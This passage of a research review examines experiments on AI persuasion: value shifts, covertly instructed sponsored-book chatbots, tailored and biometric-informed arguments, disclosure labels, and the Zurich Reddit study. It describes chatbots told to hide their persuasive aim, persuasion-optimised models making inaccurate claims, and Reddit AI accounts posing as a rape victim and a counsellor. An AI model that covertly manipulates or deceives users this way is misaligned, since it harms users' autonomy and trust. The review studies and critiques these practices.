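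The main measure compared values that serve a person's own interests, such as achievement, pleasure and independence, with values that concern other people and society, such as tradition, security and care for others. Compared with reading the summary, conversation shifted people toward the first group by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of the shift came from higher ratings for values such as achievement and power. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, in a session that usually took less than half an hour.

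Rahman and colleagues conclude that the conversations changed which values were on people's minds, not their lasting priorities. Russo and colleagues explain that an event can bring a value to mind, and a person who fills in a questionnaire immediately afterwards will rate that value more highly than usual. For example, someone who has just been discussing a promotion may briefly care more about success.

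A chatbot that was trying to change people's values might have had a longer effect. Costello's chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Rahman's models did not argue for any position, and the conversations took about four minutes longer than reading, so extra thinking time might explain some of the shift. Still, models from three companies moved people in the same direction without anyone asking them to. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models reflect the priorities of wealthy Western countries. People's opinions of the models also did not predict how much their own values shifted, which fits the covert-influence view. If each conversation has a small, temporary effect in the same direction, daily use could produce a lasting shift, or people could return to their usual priorities each time.

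### Why a change in behaviour may not be a change in values

Behaviour might be a better test, because people who come to care more about something should do more for it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of their two experiments, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with conversations about neutral topics.

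The persuasion strategies that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among people who already had. The models seem to have persuaded many people to act on something they already believed, which is important in politics but does not require a change in values.

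Donations are equally hard to interpret. In an experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people gave 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 than after talking with professional fundraisers. The researchers had told the model to explain how much good a donation would do, so the donors may have become more confident that their money would help without becoming more generous.

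### When a changed judgement is a changed value

Like a new opinion on a policy, a new judgement of a single scenario is weak evidence of a new value, because the judgement also depends on what a person believes about the facts. The scenario about the manager leaves out why he promoted his relative. If a chatbot mentions the pressure he was under, a student might lower her rating from 8 to 7 because she now assumes he had no better candidate, but she could still think favouritism is as wrong as she did before.

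Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong add that if values reliably guided people's moral judgements, people would at least judge the same scenario the same way twice. Their participants changed about half of their ratings within a week. One rating is therefore weak evidence of a person's values, whether or not they have talked to a chatbot. A consistent shift across many different scenarios is better evidence, which is another reason to give Lyu's experiments more weight than Teng's. Even so, people might learn to reason like utilitarians about life-and-death dilemmas without changing how they rank freedom, loyalty and security.

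A longer study would have to measure that ranking directly. Researchers could give people the full values questionnaire twice before the experiment, to see how much their answers normally vary, and then randomly assign them an assistant that favoured one set of values, the opposite set or neither. After several months of ordinary use, they would take the assistant away, wait some weeks and give the questionnaire again. They would also need to test people on dilemmas the assistant had never discussed and on choices that required them to give up time or money. Asking people what they thought the assistant was trying to do would help to distinguish unnoticed influence from open persuasion.

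The study would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2, by the common rule of thumb of 16 ÷ d². Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would reduce that to about 290, if those answers predicted later ones as well as they did between surveys in the Dutch panel. Young adults would be especially worth studying, because their values changed most in that panel. But many of them would change during the study whatever their assistant favoured, so researchers could tell how much of the change came from the AI only by comparing the groups.

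## Whether concealment and personal tailoring make AI more persuasive

The covert-influence view holds that people resist only the influence they notice. If so, an AI should be more persuasive when it hides its aim, and more persuasive still when it knows enough about each person to choose the arguments most likely to work on them. Researchers have tested both predictions by giving chatbots a fixed goal and varying either how openly the chatbots pursue it or what they know about each person.

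### Steering people toward a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read ebooks to pick an ebook to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. A fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored". The researchers chose these at random, so they were no better than the others on average, and someone picking blindly would choose one 20% of the time.

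One group used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. Everyone else talked to one of five AI models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, which recommended five books at a time. There were four versions of this chatbot:

- The neutral chatbot listed the sponsored book first but did nothing else to promote it.
- The forceful chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never reveal that it was doing so.
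- The labelled chatbot pushed just as strongly, but it marked sponsored books, and participants knew beforehand that it would promote some of them.
- The subtle chatbot had to promote the sponsored book without arousing suspicion, for example by describing all five books at similar length.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

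| System | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Forceful chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chatbot | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Making the chatbot's persuasion subtle roughly halved how often it was detected, but also halved its influence. The forceful chatbot scored 41 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance, while the subtle one scored 21 points above. The pattern was similar for all five AI models.

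The forceful chatbot also hid its aim, so its lead over the subtle one does not show that honesty makes a chatbot more persuasive. The labelled chatbot is a better test. The researchers ran it alongside the subtle chatbot in February 2026 and assigned participants at random. The labelled chatbot won by 15 points, even though it had told people what it was doing.

The subtle chatbot seems to have been less persuasive because it did less to promote the sponsored books. The forceful one wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and the subtle one only 29 more. The forceful chatbot also gave the other books flat, minimal descriptions or attached warnings to them much more often, and both techniques predicted that people would choose the sponsored book. After Salvi and colleagues accounted for differences like these, the 20.5-point gap between the two chatbots shrank to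 1.7 points. They did not control when the models used each technique, so this analysis cannot prove that the techniques caused the gap. But it suggests that concealment reduces persuasion mainly by ruling out methods that work.

A company might still prefer the subtle version. Among 1,000 shoppers, the forceful chatbot would produce about 205 more sponsored choices, but about 77 more people would report noticing a bias. The company would do better with the subtle version if it lost more than about 2.7 sponsored choices for each extra person who noticed, for instance because that person shopped elsewhere from then on. That is quite plausible for a shop with regular customers, and more so for an organisation that wants to change people's values and would face a scandal if they found out.

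### Keeping the book after learning the truth

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again.

| System | Kept the book at first | Switched to the dollar | Switched to the book | Kept the book in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 133 of 402 | 10 | 5 | 128 |
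| Neutral chatbot | 122 of 403 | 14 | 1 | 109 |
| Forceful chatbot | 152 of 404 | 26 | 5 | 131 |
| Labelled chatbot | 155 of 400 | 23 | 3 | 135 |
| Subtle chatbot | 154 of 403 | 24 | 3 | 133 |

The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points for each of the three persuading chatbots. Only 461 of these people had kept their book at first, so the net loss of 62 is about 13% of them, compared with 4% for the search engine.

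These totals include people who had chosen a book that was not sponsored and so had less reason to change their minds. Suppose that people with sponsored books were as likely as anyone else to keep them, and that all 26 people who gave up a book after using the forceful chatbot had sponsored ones. Even then, about 70% of the people who had kept a sponsored book would have held on to it.

Salvi and colleagues interpret the fall as psychological reactance, but they did not ask whether people felt angry or pressured. Discounting the chatbot's praise could produce the same result. A reader who learns that a chatbot was instructed to praise a thriller has good reason to expect less of the thriller, even if she doesn't mind having been steered.

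The final figures also look more like discounting. After the debriefing, between 32% and 34% of the people who had used a persuading chatbot kept their book, compared with 32% of those who had used the search engine. Learning the truth brought them back to about the level of people whom nobody had tried to persuade, whereas a boomerang would have taken them below it. (Their initial lead over the search group was small enough to be chance, so there may have been little to lose.)

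Two details fit simple discounting less well. First, people who used the labelled chatbot already knew it was promoting certain books, yet they gave up their books about as often as the others. The researchers suggest that these people learned more from the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, than from the labels. Second, 14 people gave up a book that the neutral chatbot had described fairly, while only one switched the other way. They may have resented being in the experiment, though the net fall in this group was not clearly larger than in the search group.

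Whatever the cause, the reaction was mild. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the cash, so most people who kept a book probably valued it at between one and two dollars. If those valuations were spread evenly, an average drop of about 13 cents could explain the result. People might react more strongly to learning that a chatbot had steered their views on how to raise a child.

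### Arguments fitted to the listener

A chatbot given the mother's age, job and politics might produce better arguments for the phone ban than one given no information about her. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this in short online debates with 900 participants. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

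Participants who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than those who debated a person without them. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 22% higher than with a person, which could be chance. Human debaters did no better with the facts than without. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 directly implies that the facts raised the odds by about half, but this difference was only just statistically significant, and the study had about 150 debates of each kind.

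The debates also differed from ordinary persuasion because participants had to argue for an assigned side. They tended to move further toward that side in every kind of debate except those where GPT-4 had personal facts about them. They may simply have persuaded themselves, as people who write with a biased autocomplete may do, although the shift looks like a boomerang effect.

Other researchers have tailored messages to personality. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, asked GPT-3 to write one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted participants were, the more effective they found the first advertisement compared with the second. Tailoring also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. It worked about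 as well when participants knew that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities, which counts against the idea that tailoring must be hidden to work. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated real political advertisements from Facebook as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness.

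Most of these results are ratings of how persuasive a message seems, and people can admire an advertisement without changing their minds. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Matz and colleagues also found effects on how much people were willing to pay or donate, so the benefit may extend beyond ratings. But comparing a message that suits someone with one written for the opposite personality does not show that tailoring beats a good general message, because the mismatched message may be unusually bad for that person.

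### Facts compared with tailoring

The largest test of tailoring found that it helps only a little. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 19 AI models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. The researchers tailored the conversations by giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on earlier conversations that included such information, or having a second model use the information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies. Some versions also included nine facts about the person's background and politics.

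Conversations without personal information moved people 8.5 points toward the AI's position. Using personal information added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. If an ordinary conversation moved the mother from 40 to 48.5, a personalised one would move her to about 48.9. Given the size of the experiments, this gain is probably real, but it is only about 5% of the total effect.

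Instructions about how to argue mattered more. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this by 2.3 points, more than any other strategy tested. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judgement and invites people to reflect on their own experience.

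Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of movement, and the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between conditions. The models also became less accurate. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a model told to make things up produced more false claims and was no more persuasive.

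Personal information may add so little partly because conversation is already personal. If the mother says that she worries about reaching her son in an emergency, any competent chatbot can respond to that worry without knowing her age or how she votes. The experiment measured what extra information adds to a conversation already fitted to the person. Tailoring could matter more for advertisements and other messages that people cannot answer, but the evidence there is mixed. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes work by Argyle and colleagues in which tailoring added only modestly to the effect of a well-written general message.

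Supporters of tailoring can also object that researchers have tailored messages using the wrong information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) argues that models may need to know a person's personality or moral outlook, because demographic facts are too crude. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from demographic tailoring in an earlier experiment, but in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they agree that this does not show tailoring cannot work. Reviews of the field cannot settle the matter yet either. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders across 12 comparisons, but only one of these, from the GPT-4 debates, involved personalisation.

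Comparing successful conversations with unsuccessful ones can also make tailoring look more effective than it is. In the book experiments, people were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot connected it to their tastes. But a chatbot can do that more easily when the book already suits them, and they might have chosen such a book anyway. *Personalized to Persuade* reports that personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in one such analysis by Lin and colleagues, but that this result did not hold up when they added a group whose answers were not personalised.

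### When the tailoring is wrong

An AI that tailors its arguments can also misjudge its audience. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured the effect of such mistakes in two experiments with a total of 1,300 Americans. Each person saw six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest.

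Some posts were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and the rest were tailored to someone very different. For example, an older, religious, conservative man would see a post written for young, liberal, non-religious women. Participants did not know that any posts had been tailored.

The two experiments had different results for donations. In the first, wrongly tailored posts raised less money, while correctly tailored ones did no better than general ones. In the second, correctly tailored posts raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. Correct tailoring therefore increased donations by about a quarter of a cent.

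The ratings of AI-written posts were more consistent. In both experiments, people found correctly tailored posts no more persuasive than general ones, and wrongly tailored posts less persuasive. In the second, average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.94 for general posts, 4.93 for correctly tailored ones and 4.55 for wrongly tailored ones. This supports the suspicion that comparing matched with mismatched messages exaggerates the benefit of tailoring, since the whole difference here arose because people rated mismatched posts below general ones.

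These ratings suggest that an AI that sometimes misreads people would do better with one good general message, but donations in the second experiment suggest that it would lose almost nothing by guessing. In practice, it would usually get only some things about a person wrong. The penalty for mismatched messages is also poor evidence of reactance, because an appeal written for somebody else can fail to persuade without making anyone feel pressured.

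### Hidden readings of heart rate and pupils

Most people know roughly what they have told a chatbot, but not what a headset or watch has recorded about their bodies. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset and talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions on subjects such as education and social media. In half of the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone without mentioning the measurements.

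While participants did not know that the chatbot could receive the measurements, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had them and 2.33 when it did not. Their opinions also moved further when it had them. Over the whole experiment, the measurements were associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale. People moved toward its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. They moved away in six conversations of each kind, so the hidden measurements did not lead to more shifts away from the chatbot's position.

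The extra shift is equivalent to about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error running from about one point to 18. The estimate is more than twenty times the gain from personal information in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A difference that large is a reason to treat the estimate cautiously, especially since it comes from such a small study.

It is also unclear whether the bodily signals made the chatbot more persuasive. It received the measurements and the instructions to adapt together, so the instructions alone may have changed its style. With both, 68% of its replies contained a question, compared with 92% with neither. It may have been more persuasive simply because it made more direct statements. Giving it the same instructions with another person's heart rate would help to separate these explanations.

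Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved toward its position about as much as before. Since the disclosure always came at the same point, tiredness or practice could also have affected these results. Knowing about the sensing did not make it easy to spot. One participant said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

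### The strongest persuader, and what changes when the target is a value

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if it combined the most persuasive model, instructions, training and use of personal information they had tested. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they initially disagreed with it. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

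An AI that persuades subtly and tailors its case to the person is therefore probably not the most persuasive kind. For books and policies, the most effective approach so far is to argue at length and with conviction. Using personal information helps a little, but having to appear impartial weakens the effect considerably. This fits poorly with the covert-influence view, but it does not support the backlash view much either, since the chatbots that pushed hardest for a book were also the most successful. However, warm praise for a novel threatens people's freedom much less than an order does.

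Tailoring may work differently for values, partly because it usually appeals to values people already have. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write appeals for action on climate change for people who cared especially about loyalty or fairness. The loyalty version was about protecting the people and places that readers love. Someone persuaded by it would support climate policy out of loyalty, and loyalty would rank as high among her values as before, or perhaps higher.

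In the same way, a chatbot that knew how much the mother cared about freedom could argue that a ban would free pupils from the pressure to answer every message. To lower freedom in her ranking, however, it would have to use what it knew about her to argue against something she cares about. It might recall that she once refused to let her son give up swimming lessons, and ask why his choice had not mattered then. None of these experiments tested whether such an argument would work better than a general one.

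The advantage of information over moral or personal appeals might also shrink or disappear, since facts alone cannot settle which value should come first.

Time might matter most. People pick a book in a few minutes, but a lasting change in values would probably take many conversations, and each would give them another chance to notice. Suppose the mother had a 5% chance of noticing the influence in any one conversation, which is roughly the difference in detection between the subtle and neutral chatbots. If the chances were independent, the probability that she would notice at least once in 50 conversations would be

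1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The true figure is probably lower, because someone who misses the influence once is likely to miss it again, and a persuader could push more gently in each conversation, though it would then need more of them.

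## What happens when people learn that an AI was trying to persuade them

Each conversation with a persuasive AI may give people another chance to notice that it is trying to persuade them, so how they react when they notice matters. On the backlash view, they should turn against the position the AI was promoting, while on the modest-updating view they should still move toward it, but less than if they hadn't noticed.

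People can learn of an attempt to persuade them before, during or after the conversation. The mother might read a notice before she asks a chatbot about the phone ban. She might become suspicious while talking to it, because it keeps returning to the subject. She might read in a newspaper, months later, that the chatbot's owner had set it up to promote the ban. A notice lets her question each argument as she hears it. By the time she reads the newspaper, she may have accepted the arguments and forgotten where they came from. Several large experiments have tested notices, and a few have looked at suspicion. Hardly any have tested late discovery, although the backlash view predicts the strongest reaction in that case.

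### Labels that identify an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people discount a message because an AI wrote it. They gave 1,601 Americans a short argument by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author.

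On average, support for the policies rose by 9.74 points out of 100. People who saw the AI label ended up 0.11 points more favourable than people who saw no label, with a margin of error of just under two points. Many people did learn from the label that an AI had written the message. Without it, 39% thought the author was human and 31% thought it was an AI. With it, about 95% believed the author was an AI, but the arguments persuaded them about as much. Calling the model an "expert" may have offset some distrust.

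Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots, and of other AI systems meant to interact directly with people, to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) points out that a label saying so identifies the system but not its purpose. The mother would learn from the label that she was talking to a machine, but not that a maker of phone pouches had instructed the machine to win her over. A separate EU regulation on political advertising requires advertisers to name their sponsor and explain how they targeted the recipient, but it does not govern chatbots.

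### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a label with a fuller disclosure in late July 2026, days before Article 50 took effect. They asked 1,500 British adults for their opinion on one of 60 policies, then had them talk to a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and used the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, including an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. All the participants knew that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy.

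One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card and a banner with the EU's label for AI-generated content. A third saw the same label, the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, its actual instructions and a warning that it had been told to hide its aim. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in, so it could not adapt.

The first row of this table gives the average change in support. The other rows are ratings from 1 to 7, estimated for someone who began with a neutral opinion of the policy.

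| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement toward the policy (out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of the attempt to persuade | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Sense of manipulation | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Arguing back in one's head | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Anger | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's approach | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Support for penalising the campaign | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

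The AI label on its own had almost no effect on persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect larger than about two points in either direction. In all three groups, 98% or 99% of people knew that they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

The instructions cut persuasion in half. If the mother had started at 40, she would have reached about 53 with no disclosure or with the AI label, and about 46 after reading the instructions. The average person who read the instructions still moved toward the policy, but by less, which is discounting. A boomerang would have taken the mother below 40.

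Some of those people did not take in what they read, since only 79% of them could correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect on the people who did take it in by dividing the average reduction by the difference that the card made to recall:

6.66 ÷ 0.777 ≈ 8.6 points

This assumes that the card had no effect on people who didn't remember it. If those who did would otherwise have moved by the usual 13 points, they still moved by four or five.

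Their other reactions also look more like discounting than reactance. They argued back more, and 15.5% of them wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced" to the chatbot, about twice the share in the other groups. But their anger stayed close to the bottom of the scale, and the rise over the AI-label group was small enough to be chance. In Dillard and Shen's model, reactance is a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, and here only the negative thoughts clearly increased. Friestad and Wright's idea of persuasion knowledge fits better, since people who recognise a persuader's aim can examine the arguments more critically without getting angry.

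An average rise of 6.3 points does not rule out that some people became less supportive. The average would be the same if support had fallen by 10 points for one person in five and risen by about 10.4 for everyone else. Counting the people whose support fell would not settle this either, because the experiment had no comparison group that discussed something unrelated. People who had opposed the policy from the start were angrier and argued back more than others overall, but reading the instructions did not significantly widen the gap.

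The experiment also does not show how people react when they discover a persuader they had not suspected. Participants who saw no disclosure still knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, and their average awareness of the persuasion attempt was above the midpoint of the scale. Reading the chatbot's instructions raised that average by little more than half a point. Learning about the persuasion attempt may have mattered less than seeing it in writing, or learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim. The experiment tested the card as a whole, so it cannot separate these explanations.

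The disclosure also made people discount accurate information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used AI models to check the chatbot's factual claims and found about 96% of them accurate. But a reader who knows that a campaign chose the facts has good reason to wonder what it left out. Halving the facts' influence could therefore be sensible caution or an overreaction, depending on what the campaign omitted.

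### A general warning

A general warning may help people resist persuasion even if they don't see the AI's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some participants a short warning that AI models can have motives other than accuracy, and that companies or users can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced how far people moved toward the AI's position by 48%, nearly the same proportion as the British disclosure. In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the AI would take, but this made no significant difference.

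The true reduction may have been larger. For people with a clear opinion, the AI always argued the opposite, so regression to the mean would have moved them toward its position even without any persuasion. For example, if regression accounted for two points of an eight-point shift without a warning and two points of a four-point shift with one, the warning cut real persuasion from six points to two, or by two-thirds. If regression accounted for more than half of the shift without a warning, the warning could even have caused a small boomerang effect. That is unlikely, because chatbots have moved opinions by similar amounts in experiments that compared them with unrelated conversations.

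However, warnings made no measurable difference in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' autocomplete experiment. This may be because people talking to a chatbot expect to hear arguments and can answer them, whereas people using autocomplete are busy writing and only have to decide whether the next few words are acceptable.

Orchinik and Rand also found no significant fall in trust in generative AI as a whole. Participants seem to have treated the warning as a reason to be careful in that conversation rather than to distrust every chatbot.

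### Judging a campaign from a description

People can accept some of a campaign's arguments and still think less of the campaign. In the British experiment, reading the instructions made people more inclined to call the organisation untrustworthy, refuse it support and want the public to hold it to account (last row of the table). The change was about a third of a point, and the average person still found the campaign's approach slightly more acceptable than not.

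Most people will hear about persuasive chatbots from the news before they knowingly meet one. To study how people might react, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them and imagine that a campaign on the other side had contacted them about it. The imagined campaigner was either a human or an AI chatbot, and either gave them information or tried to change their opinion.

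Each figure below is the average difference on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Avoiding such campaigns in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Criticism of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
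| Interest in taking part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except three of the four for interest in taking part. People objected both to the intention to persuade and to the use of AI, but apparently for different reasons. The intention to persuade mainly made them feel that their freedom was under threat, as reactance theory predicts. The use of AI had a much smaller effect on that feeling but did at least as much damage to the organisation's reputation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people see political persuasion as a job for humans, who can be held socially accountable for what they say.

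The persuasive chatbot received the worst ratings, but they were no worse than the separate effects of AI and persuasion added together. The researchers had expected people's objections to AI and to persuasion to reinforce each other. In the United States the effects added up, while in the United Kingdom they partly overlapped on four of the six ratings. Using AI there raised criticism of the organisation by about 0.63 points when the contact only gave information, but by 0.33 when it tried to persuade.

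Someone who judges a description hasn't heard any arguments, so her answer shows what she thinks of the practice, not whether it would work on her. She may call a persuasive chatbot unacceptable and then find that it makes a good point about school phones. The wording of the descriptions may also explain some of the difference in perceived threat. The persuasive version mentioned "persuasion techniques", while the informational version said the campaign would let people decide what to do with the information. Reactance researchers use similar reminders to make messages feel less threatening.

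The two studies suggest that people can find a persuasive chatbot more acceptable when they have talked to it than when they have only read a description. Both studies asked British people the same three questions about whether the campaign's approach was acceptable. People who read a description of a persuasive chatbot rated the campaign about 3.1 out of 7. People who had talked to one rated its campaign about 4.5 after reading its instructions. The gap partly reflects the choice of issues. The descriptions were of an opponent's campaign on a subject that people cared about deeply, while the conversations were about policies that many participants thought only moderately important. But a polite exchange of facts may also have been less unpleasant than the conversation that readers of the description imagined.

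### Suspicion during ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether people become suspicious of a chatbot they use every week. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's version had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version could raise the subject only when it fitted the conversation.

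People in this group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias, than people with the unmodified chatbot. Only some of them had heard the arguments. The secret instructions increased the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. If only those people became more suspicious, their average rise was

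0.131 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.26 points

Even this suspicion was mild. The people who felt it sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the chatbot about as much, but they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried to persuade millions of customers this way could lose some of them without causing a scandal.

The group's opinions still moved toward the chatbot's position, but by only 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Suspicion probably does not explain the small effect. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to four in ten people, and when it did, it typically wrote only about 54 words on the subject.

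Another group used the unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. They rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn did. Their opinions still moved 0.36 standard deviations toward its position, ten times as far as eight weeks of covert persuasion had moved the first group's. Recognising persuasion therefore does not stop it from working, although the British disclosure suggests that this conversation might have moved people further if they had not recognised the attempt.

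People's opinions of a persuader and of the subject can change separately, as they also seemed to in Wei and colleagues' small headset study.

### Discovery afterwards on Reddit

The best-known case of people finding out afterwards comes from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes or seriously challenges their view, they can award the commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum to find out how persuasive they would be.

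The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 that moderators later released. For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies, a language model ranked them, and one of the accounts posted the top-ranked one after a random delay. For some replies, another model first studied the poster's history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for this step, which included the false claim that the users had given informed consent.

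The accounts also claimed false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the comments and found that the accounts claimed a personal identity in 43% of them and appealed to invented personal experience in about 65%.

PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the researchers found the AI comments three to six times more persuasive than human ones. That figure calls for caution because a delta shows only that a person found an argument good enough to reward, and they may not still hold the new opinion a month later. The accounts could also invent whatever experience suited the argument, while honest commenters had to rely on their own. Some members of the forum pointed out that the researchers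 could not be sure that everyone they persuaded was human.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users about it on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators rejected this and replied, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that such research did not require experiments on people who had not consented.

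Users responded with about 1,500 comments, and trust was a recurring theme. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the research team.

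The university's position changed as the criticism grew. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended the value of the findings and said suppressing them would be disproportionate. Days later, it announced that the researchers had decided not to publish and that the committee planned to review such projects more strictly.

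This backlash led the researchers to give up publishing the study, which defeated at least one of its purposes. People were angry at the researchers and at the practice of deceiving forum users, but nobody measured whether users who had awarded deltas went back to their earlier opinions, kept their new ones or became more opposed to the new ones than they had been before the study.

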